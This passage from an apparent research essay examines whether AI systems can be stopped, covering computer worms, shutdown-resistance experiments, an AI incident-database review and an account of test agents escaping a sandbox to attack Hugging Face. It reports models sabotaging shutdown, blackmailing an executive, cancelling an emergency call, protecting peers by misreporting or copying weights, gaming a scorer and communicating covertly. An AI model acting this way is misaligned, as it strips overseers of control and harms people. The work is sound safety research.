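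Morris had underestimated how often copies of the worm would meet, and the extra copies overloaded the computers, so the precaution against being stopped caused much of the harm. He and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

*Computer Security* (1989), by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, on a network of over 60,000. Experts at universities removed it from most sites within two days, although nobody was in charge of the response. The worm could not get back in once administrators had closed the security holes, and nobody revised its one method of resisting removal.

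### Conficker, 2008–09

Conficker's author did revise the worm. It appeared on November 21, 2008, and infected Windows computers whose owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released four weeks earlier. The infected computers formed a botnet. Each day they all generated the same list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for instructions, so the author needed to register only one address to reach the whole botnet.

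Researchers worked out which addresses were on the lists and registered them first. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology written for ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, describes how one small firm, Support Intelligence, paid for the registrations itself until others contributed. The arrangement was fragile. Another firm had used the same method against a botnet called Srizbi in late 2008, but after about two weeks it could no longer afford to continue, and Srizbi's creators regained control.

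On February 12, 2009, Microsoft announced a coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's author. The author responded with new versions. Within about a week researchers had found one that could receive updates without contacting a listed address. By early March they had found another that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from April 1, spread over 110 top-level domains such as .com and the country codes. It also let infected computers pass updates to one another directly. The group had less than three weeks to win cooperation in over 100 countries, and some national registries would not block addresses without a court order.

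The March version was also hard to remove. It turned off Windows' automatic updates and safe mode and blocked the websites of antivirus companies. Once a second it looked for security tools by name and closed any it found. This is shutdown resistance, though the program did only what its author had programmed it to do.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, concluded that the Working Group had largely kept the worm's author from using the botnet. The study relied mostly on interviews with the Working Group's own members for this conclusion, and it acknowledges that the publicity may have scared the author off. Nearly a million computers received the new version despite the blocking, and in April 2009 somebody used them to install fake antivirus software, apparently after renting access from the author. Members considered their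 biggest failure to be that they could not clean the infected machines. Piscitello cites an estimate that about seven million were still infected in October 2009.

So the group contained Conficker by defending a bottleneck, the address system, every day with considerable effort, but the program kept running on millions of computers. Anyone hoping to contain a widely copied AI system would need a comparable bottleneck, and a system that could work without instructions from outside might not have one.

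### WannaCry, 2017, and Emotet, 2021

The WannaCry worm, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, spread on May 12, 2017, to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, saw that it contacted an unregistered web address, which he registered for about $10 to track the infections. He did not know that the worm checked the address before doing anything else and quit if it got an answer, so his registration unintentionally worked as an off switch. He later suggested that its creators had added the check to keep the worm from being studied in researchers' test systems, some of which answer every request.

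Hutchins stopped the worm within hours, alone and by accident, but the files it had locked stayed locked. Altered versions appeared within days, and attackers tried to knock his web address offline so that the worm would start again. More than a year later, a variant stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC because some of its machines lacked the patch.

Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to the more than one million computers it infected. In January 2021, after an investigation of about two years, police in eight countries took over the servers that controlled it. They redirected the infected computers to their own servers, and in April German police used that connection to deliver an update that deleted the program. This stopped Emotet far more completely than Conficker had been stopped, because police reached the copies on infected computers as well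 as the servers that controlled them. Emotet returned in November 2021, when people used another criminal botnet, TrickBot, to install a new version.

### Where these cases resemble capable AI

Capable AI might be hard to stop because it persists, spreads, or adapts to the people trying to stop it. Earlier cases provide more evidence about some of these possibilities than others.

| | What it did against being stopped | Spread | Who adapted to the responders |
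|---|---|---|---|
| A300 autopilot | Opposed the pilot's steering, but not disconnection | One aircraft | Nobody |
| MCAS | Reset after each correction; cut-out switches stopped it | One aircraft per fault | Nobody |
| Morris worm | Ignored every seventh sign that it was already present | Up to 6,000 computers | The author, in advance |
| Conficker | Closed removal tools and blocked updates | Millions of computers | The author, within days and weeks |
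| WannaCry | Little; one web address switched it off | Over 200,000 computers | Other people, within days |
| Emotet | Hid from security software | Over a million computers | People, after ten months |

Conficker is a strong precedent for a program spreading beyond the reach of any single authority. It ran on computers in nearly every country, and most of their owners did not know they were infected. A large AI model needs much more powerful hardware than a worm does, so it could not hide on an ordinary office computer. But responders would face a similar problem of coordinating strangers across borders, and Piscitello's warning that blocking addresses "does not scale" applies to any defense that needs more people each time the attacker adds targets.

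Some earlier programs also resisted being stopped, in a limited way. Morris and Conficker's author both anticipated how people would try to stop their programs and wrote in countermeasures. An investigator examining only an infected machine would see software that resisted removal. Knowing that the software had no wish to survive would not help her much, and the same would be true of an AI system.

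Conficker is the most informative case on whether programs adapted to being stopped, because the responders cut many copies off from the author. Millions of computers kept the early versions, which went on generating the same kind of daily list of addresses long after the responders had shown that they could block every address on it. Only the copies that received new code from the author behaved differently, so the adaptation came from a person, through updates. Emotet fits this pattern as well. Police deleted the program, and it stayed gone until people reinstalled it.

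Some programs did react to obstruction without waiting for their authors. The later version of Conficker could turn to other infected computers when the addresses were blocked, but its author had written that fallback beforehand. Since about 1990 some viruses have rewritten their own code with each new copy to escape detection, though they do so whether or not anybody is looking for them. The A300's autopilot came closest to responding in the moment, since it offset the first officer's push while he was making it, but it could vary only the angle of the stabilizer.

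None of these programs found its own way around a countermeasure that its makers had not foreseen. Six well-known cases cannot rule out an obscure exception, and criminals do not publish their failures or their best work. But Conficker could get around a new obstacle only after a person had noticed it and written new code. A program that could do that work itself would avoid that delay, and cutting it off from its author would do less to contain it.

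## Whether AI models resist shutdown in experiments

Unlike Conficker, an AI model can write new code for itself, so it might get around a shutdown that its makers expected to work. Since 2025 several research groups have tested whether models do this, typically by giving a model a task, arranging a shutdown that would interrupt it, and counting how often the model interferes with the shutdown.

Rates of shutdown resistance range from zero to nearly 100 percent, depending on the model, the wording of its instructions and how contrived the situation is. Researchers disagree about whether models interfere to keep themselves running, to finish their work, or because they misread which instruction takes priority. The cause matters for stopping AI systems because clearer instructions should fix a misreading but might do little about a drive to survive.

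### Interrupted arithmetic

The largest experiment comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In each trial, a model requested and worked through math problems one at a time. Partway through, it received a notice that its next request would run a script to shut it down. Thorstad, who also gives the rates for individual models, explains that a model counted as resisting only if it still managed to answer later problems, so failed attempts to interfere did not count.

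OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to allow the shutdown. With this instruction in the user prompt, the message that sets the task, GPT-5's resistance rate fell to 0 percent and o3's to 2 percent, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. When they added that it should shut down even if this interfered with its current task, Grok 4's rate fell only to 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent when they told the model that the shutdown instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

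Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, which a model receives before any user's message. This is a practical problem because developers usually put standing rules there, and a company would naturally do the same with a rule about shutting down. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to (95 percent confidence interval, 96 to 98 percent). That figure is well above the 72 percent that Thorstad gives for the user prompt, so it probably comes from trials with the instruction in the system prompt. The interval is narrow because they measured one model precisely in one set-up, and it doesn't indicate how the model would behave on other work.

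In BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a researcher outside Palisade reproduced the effect on a small scale by rerunning Palisade's published code on OpenAI's o4-mini. The system prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, but the model resisted in about 15 percent of 100 runs.

### What clearer instructions changed

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models in Palisade's test were mostly confused. They built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately after the notice, triggering its own shutdown.

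| What the model was told, or when the shutdown came | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and complying means continuing to request problems | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

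The 7 percent isn't comparable to Palisade's rates because it comes from a much stricter measure. In many of the other runs, the model only tried to submit its answers early or save them. Sometimes it made no request at all because it thought doing nothing was how to accept the shutdown, so the researchers explained how to comply.

The model also often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge. It did so in 33 percent of the runs where it failed to comply without a warning, and in 89 percent of a smaller number of failures where it had a warning. Neither o3 nor o4-mini tried to avoid shutdown under the clarified instructions, over 500 samples.

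A result of 100 percent in 1,000 runs is strong evidence, but it does not rule out rare failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3 percent, 1,000 runs would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. At that rate, a company that stopped thousands of agents a day could see several failures a day. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade had clarified its own instructions without eliminating the resistance, and its wording also worked less well when Google DeepMind tested it in Google DeepMind's set-up.

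In the discussion under the post, people agreed on these results but disagreed about what they mean. One commenter argued that the models had reasoned exactly as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, since being shut down would have kept them from finishing, and had merely given more weight to an explicit order. A co-author replied that the experiment was evidence only that the models wanted to finish the task in front of them, not that they had learned to preserve themselves in general.

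The author's distinction is a good one, but as Russell's coffee example shows, the theorists' argument does not assume that a machine wants to survive for its own sake. The DeepMind results are therefore evidence against an instinct for self-preservation, and fairly encouraging about obedience, but they do not refute that argument.

### Threats of replacement

In Palisade's experiment, shutdown would only have interrupted a model's work on a list of sums. Models had more to lose in an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which the company published in June 2025. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes how the researchers put 16 models from several companies to work as email agents at fictional firms, with harmless goals such as promoting American industry. A model reading the firm's email could learn that an executive planned to replace it and that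 he was having an affair. The researchers counted how often it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

Five leading models from five companies resorted to blackmail in 79 to 96 percent of runs. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. The models cancelled it in about 60 percent of runs on average, and only Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Blackmail targets the decision to shut a model down, whereas the models Palisade tested interfered with carrying out the shutdown.

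None of the models blackmailed anyone in control runs without a threat, so the threat caused the behavior. It is less clear which part of the threat mattered. In some runs the researchers gave the model no goal and told it that its replacement would perform better and share its goals entirely. A model trying only to get the work done should have accepted this, but Salib reports that blackmail rates stayed high. This is the study's best evidence for something like a drive to survive. However, when Claude Opus 4 received a similar assurance, it wrote in its reasoning that nobody could verify it and that being wiped would end its ability to pursue its mandate, so its stated reason was still partly about the goal.

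In another set of runs, nothing threatened the model, but the firm had changed direction and its interests now conflicted with the model's assigned goal. An apparent competitor asked for confidential plans, and every model leaked them in some runs, at rates from 4 to 100 percent. The conflict over goals was enough to produce serious misconduct.

The scenarios were designed to leave the models few options. Some included emails showing that other employees had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind, and Salib expects that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. When Anthropic had models consider whether they were in a test, the models misbehaved less in the runs where they suspected they were. The test rates may therefore understate how often models would misbehave outside a test. This result doesn't show that the models believed the story in the remaining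 runs.

Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that earlier findings of this sort came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Without such language, which businesses rarely use, scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the high rates Salib describes in runs with no assigned goal. The scenario itself may account for much of the difference, since real email agents rarely find evidence of an affair alongside an order to replace them.

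### When the shutdown threatens another model

Companies increasingly use one AI model to supervise another, so a person deciding whether to halt a model may depend on another model's report. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses tested how reliable such a supervisor would be. They covered seven models in the first version of their work, in spring 2026, and eight in the version listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*.

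The test models worked at a fictional AI company, where they graded another model's performance or managed the server that held its weights. Doing the work honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the test models to prevent this, and they knew of the other model only through records of past dealings with it. All of them protected it in some trials by misreporting its performance, interfering with its shutdown or copying its weights. Kahn reports a highest rate of 99.7 percent, for Gemini 3 Flash interfering with the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead tended to refuse the task openly and argue that the other model deserved an appeal. Open refusal is much less dangerous because the manager knows about it and can reassign the task.

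These rates are unstable. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested five of the models with 50 runs per condition and found the same direction of effect in most scenarios. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's group then reran Gemini 3 Flash with its own unchanged set-up and also got different results. Google may have changed the model without changing its name, in which case nobody can check the 99.7 percent figure any more.

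The replication also replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. Fifty runs per condition could have missed a modest difference, but the result is decent evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. The models seem to have acted more like a grader who doesn't want to get a colleague fired, which suggests that a model might also be lenient toward a person's bad work.

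Some models also resisted their own shutdown more often when they knew of another model. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials when it knew of a peer and in 1 percent when it did not. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, by Yang, reports larger increases in a controlled experiment, from 1 to 43 percent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Its summary of results mentions no such increase for the other two models tested. Still, a developer who tests a model alone may underestimate how often it will resist shutdown when working with other models.

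*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff, September 23, 2026) is the widest study of groups of agents. Financial Express reported that, across 17 models, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 percent of multi-agent runs and 8.4 percent of control runs. Because some interference also occurred in the control runs, the difference of about 30 percentage points is the better measure of the group's effect.

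etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a German trade-press report, explains that the agents had no task to finish before the shutdown and were only to explore their environment. This removed one obvious motive for interfering. The agents interfered more when the shutdown seemed more final and when more agents were present, and less when the agent being shut down was unfamiliar. Forbidding interference reduced it but did not end it, and presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably.

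Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped nearly all interference, unless carrying out the task would itself trigger the shutdown. Agents in real use nearly always have a task, so the 38.3 percent figure probably overstates how often they would interfere. The exception is still worrying because it would apply to a supervising agent whose job includes shutting down other agents.

### Newer models and ordinary work

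Two studies from 2026 put models in situations closer to office work. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven jobs, such as preserving a training run before a cost limit ended it. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In several jobs, the shortcut meant overriding shutdown or maintenance controls. The other shortcuts included taking another team's budget, so the overall rate at which models took shortcuts does not measure shutdown resistance alone.

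The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The researchers also varied the conditions one at a time:

- Blocking the official route, so that only the shortcut could finish the job, raised the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210.
- Calling the job critical made no difference to the rate.
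- Adding "existential" framing to a critical job lowered the rate by half a percentage point.
- When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it was useless for the job.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 runs and judged that the model was pursuing its assigned job in 83. In 74 of those it tried the official route first, and in 69 it opened the relevant policy or a document that marked the limits. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, 13 of 18 runs with a blocked route ended in a shortcut. Reminding the model of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving it an approved way to report that it was stuck.

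*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models comply with an actual order to stop. The researchers inserted a stop request at various points in recorded sessions of AI agents doing software work, then asked each of seven models to respond. The sessions came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line jobs; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. The requests took six forms, from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the team had cancelled the task. Each model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorized operator. One of the researchers, Thornley, has argued that resistance is hard to rule out.

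Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. The researchers also tried unsigned requests on the two sets of test problems, and planted fake requests in files the agent would read. The table shows results for Terminal-Bench, where the rates were mostly highest.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, signature check available | Ignored a genuine request, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
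|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

These rates are much lower than in the arithmetic experiment, at least for models that could check who was asking. Without that check, several models seemed to face a tradeoff between ignoring genuine requests and obeying fake ones, much like the one Uber's engineers faced over hard braking. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests and almost never obeyed a fake one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly anyone. A low rate of resistance can therefore be a problem too, if it means that any stranger can stop the model.

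The SWE-chat figures may be slightly too high. Biyani and colleagues counted a model as non-compliant if it chose to defer the shutdown, but in 18.5 percent of the non-compliant responses they classified, the model chose "defer" while otherwise agreeing to stop. Excluding those responses would lower the non-compliance rate from 1.4 percent to about 1.1 percent.

The researchers also asked other AI models to judge whether each transcript came from a test. These judges were nearly certain that the transcripts from the sets of test problems did, but they rated the SWE-chat transcripts about as likely to be tests as a sample of genuine ones. The 1.4 percent on SWE-chat is therefore the most believable figure for ordinary coding work.

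### Survival, unfinished work or misunderstanding

If models resisted shutdown in order to survive, they should resist being wiped more than being interrupted, and should resist after finishing a job as well as during it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini did neither in DeepMind's tests. In *ShutdownMod*, the models complied most reliably in all three settings when the message said their task had been cancelled. Cancelling a task removes a model's reason to keep working but does not make shutdown any less final. However, that message did not mention terminating the model, so it may have seemed less threatening than the others.

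The main evidence on the other side comes from Knecht's agents and the goal-free runs at Anthropic, which a drive to finish tasks doesn't explain well. But in Knecht's experiment the protective behavior nearly disappeared when the agents were given an unrelated task, which would be surprising if they had a strong drive to protect another agent. Song told Kahn that her team did not know why models protected one another. Her group's possible explanations include role-playing, patterns copied from training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve other models. Role-playing seems especially plausible for Anthropic's scenarios, which resemble thriller plots.

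Unfinished work has more support as a cause. Models took far more shortcuts when the official route was blocked and nothing else would finish the job, and in most cases their own explanations linked the shortcut to the job. On SWE-bench, they also ignored stop requests more often late in a session, when some claimed to be nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its token budget (the amount of text it could process) as a reason to hurry, although the message had told it to stop. The models' explanations may not reflect what produced the behavior, but the increase in shortcuts when the official route was blocked does not depend on those explanations.

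Misunderstanding explains much of the arithmetic results and some of the later ones. On Terminal-Bench, the model called the stop request suspicious in 38.6 percent of the responses that ignored it. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check. But misunderstanding cannot explain why Grok 4 resisted in 67 percent of trials after the researchers had told it to shut down even if that left its task unfinished. On SWE-chat, 60.8 percent of the responses that ignored a request came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine, so misunderstanding cannot explain those either.

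On balance, unfinished work seems to be the main cause of resistance to shutdown, and the clarity of the instructions has a large effect on how often it leads to resistance. An operator who wants an agent to stop should therefore probably cancel its task as well as order it to shut down. This takes little effort and would do no harm if the explanation turned out to be wrong.

### Thorstad's case against generalizing

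Thorstad gives four reasons why Palisade's results are weak evidence about what future systems would do when an existential catastrophe was at stake.

He points out that the models were not doing any significant harm. A model that resists shutdown to finish its math problems might still stop at once if its operator told it that people were in danger. This is a serious objection to predictions about catastrophe, but a weaker one for ordinary shutdowns, because an agent that is wasting money or deleting files may be no more able to detect the harm than Knight's router was.

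He also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. Researchers have since tested many other models and tasks, which weakens this objection. It still has some force because the rates vary enormously between designs, and the replications support the direction of an effect more strongly than its size.

Thorstad's third reason is that the resistance came largely from one of thirteen models, Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually risky. This is true of trials in which the user prompt told the models to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did, and Schlatter and colleagues name Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that sometimes interfered. Grok 4's successor, Grok 4.6, did well in *ShutdownMod*, although that was a different test and did not let models tamper with anything. If this is an improvement,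 it suggests that developers can reduce resistance from one version to the next. It also means that a model's record is a poor guide to whether the next model will resist more or less.

Finally, Thorstad cites the success that Rajamanoharan and Nanda of DeepMind had with clearer instructions. But they tested their wording on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, not on Grok 4, which he considers the main problem. Two of the three models they tested had also been easy or fairly easy to persuade with simpler wording. And somebody has to write the clear instruction before the agent starts work. In an emergency, the operator will be dealing with an agent whose instructions other people wrote, possibly without thinking about shutdown.

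The experiments could also make models look safer than they are. *ShutdownMod* measures only what a model does after a request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making a request would score as fully compliant. They also gave the models goals only through instructions, so their results do not cover a model that picked up an unwanted goal in training.

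## Why AI systems were not stopped in real incidents

Shutdown experiments always include an attempt to stop the model, but in a real incident there may be no attempt, or it may come after the harm is done. For the second version of *The Law of Stop*, dated October 4, 2026, Perez reviewed about 1,400 AI incidents and found that nothing stopped the system in roughly four out of five.

### How often anything stopped the system

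The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of harms and near harms in which an AI system played a necessary part, from deepfakes to car crashes. Perez used 80 of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 to develop questions about whether the AI system was central to the harm, what stopped it (if anything did), and what could have stopped it. He then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer these questions about the other 1,400 incidents without seeing each other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed before working through the full set, and decided the contested cases involving agentic systems or physical harm himself.

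The analysis excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental. Of the 1,213 that remained, 972 had no stop of any kind. In one of those 972, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child in 2016 and resumed its patrol once the path was clear.

In the other 241 cases, an organization usually stepped in. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, accounts for only 32.

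Even these 241 include some late stops. Perez says that withdrawing a system after a completed harm does not count, but he counts Uber's suspension of road tests after the fatal Tempe crash and the grounding of the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Both decisions may have prevented further deaths, but they came too late to prevent the original harm. The share of systems stopped in time to do that must therefore be below 20 percent.

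This evidence can't be used to estimate the odds of stopping an AI system in general, because the database lists things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm rarely makes the news. Perez acknowledges this and notes that the database includes some near harms, but these only partly make up for the missing successful stops.

### What was missing when nothing stopped it

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it, as at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something needed for it was missing.

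In 506 of those 632, a means of stopping the system existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional power to use it or to make somebody else use it. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew for years, but neither the courts that heard the challenges nor any other body halted it. In the remaining 126 cases, somebody would have had to build the technology to stop the system.

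The gap is mostly legal across all the incidents, but this result is a poor guide to agents. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision. This definition includes driverless cars and patrol robots, but not automatic emergency braking. The table sorts his 1,213 incidents by how autonomous the system was. The row for unused stops comes from subtracting his other figures.

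| | Not agentic | Assists a human decision | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Something stopped the system | 155 (18%) | 48 (23%) | 38 (32%) |
| Stop available, nobody used it | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Legal authority missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technology missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |

When an agentic system lacked a stop, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. For physical harms, it was technical in 51 of 64. But one result in the table supports the view that AI will repeat old failures: in 47 of the 82 incidents where an agentic system kept going, a stop was available and nobody used it.

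That figure is uncertain. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of incidents, and Perez says it is hard to distinguish a stop that went unused from one that was missing. His classifications of how autonomous the systems were are also among the less reliable ones. When he rechecked 24 answers on which the models had agreed, most of them hard cases, he changed five.

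The legal finding also depends on a classification choice. Perez coded harms from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps because he thought the main things missing were a duty on platforms and a remedy that works across borders. He concedes that someone who gave more weight to the difficulty of screening such content would call many of them technical. His legal gaps include 236 informational harms. If all of them were technical, which is an extreme assumption, 362 of the 632 gaps would be technical and the overall result would reverse.

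Stops became more common as autonomy rose, from 18 to 32 percent of cases. With the type of harm held constant, the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones. Perez doesn't know whether this reflects institutions' wariness of autonomous machines or the greater danger they pose. Vehicles may also explain the result, since a regulator can suspend a taxi company's permit. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked the technology for a stop, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. The trend is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI model working through other companies' computers would be stopped.

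Perez found only two cases of a system resisting interruption. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither case closely resembles an agent planning to avoid being shut down. A car would also pull away if it wrongly judged that the traffic stop was over, and a first fix can fail for ordinary reasons, as Knight's did.

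### How agents came to attack Hugging Face

Perez's data end in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents responsible were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can use a particular flaw to break into software. OpenAI ran the test in sealed environments called sandboxes, with some safeguards off to see the models' full abilities.

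Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that were not supposed to communicate with one another found that they could leave messages on a shared server that supplied software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had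 trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to finish their work, which fits the laboratory results. Agents with impossible tasks wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could pass anyway. Within hours they had found a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained by the wrong method, so they broke into another company's servers to solve that problem. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

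The transcripts also contain evidence against a simple drive to survive. Some agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their own runs to gather information for the others, and several crashed as a result. Agents recruiting for these experiments looked for volunteers with little working budget left, so the volunteers often risked little.

### What OpenAI noticed and decided

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

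People at OpenAI had noticed the problem by June 27, but they did not decide to halt the system. Perhaps they thought a hacking alert was normal during a hacking test. Unlike Knight's staff with their warning emails, OpenAI's responders read the alert, investigated it and understood much of what was happening.

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic knocked out the package server. Responders investigating the outage found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and by July 6 had rebuilt it and blocked the agents' route to administrator control. Evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the importance of the agents' communication, although the June 27 responders had already identified a message board.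 This fits well with what Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

Stopping the June run would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the attacking agents came from runs launched on or after July 7. OpenAI would also have had to keep the model out of such tests until it understood why agents in a sealed environment were working together to get out. Similarly, Knight had repaired only the system at fault after its smaller failure in 2011.

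Most of this account of what staff knew comes from OpenAI. The company asked Wijk and colleagues, who were outside researchers, to cover June 26 to July 13, but nearly everything they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. Their review did not extend to OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact their report, though they said it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts and could not rule out that it had misled them.

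### Who ended the attack

Agents were on the public internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8. Over the next three days they collected Hugging Face users' credentials that were exposed online. On Saturday, July 11, they began running commands on the company's servers, and within 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of its machines.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring, which uses language models to separate real threats from noise in security data, detected the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, and on July 13 they locked the agents out. They could do this without knowing whose agents these were or which model was behind them because they controlled the machines under attack. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder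 within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed the events in hours. Open weights make a model harder to recall, but in this case they helped the defenders.

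The agents that were still active did little to resist the lockout, judging by the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues published. One concluded from the errors that the service was overloaded and planned to wait. Another considered creating a new credential, found that it lacked the access, and also decided to wait. A third told the others that a stolen credential no longer worked.

Most of the attackers had already gone by then. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. All eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the runs, because they had not seen the agents discuss a time when many would run out of budget, but they did not know what the process was. OpenAI's list of key events does not include a decision to end the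 runs. The biggest drop in the attack may therefore have been luck, so it can't be counted as a successful attempt to stop the agents.

### How long it took OpenAI to stop its own agents

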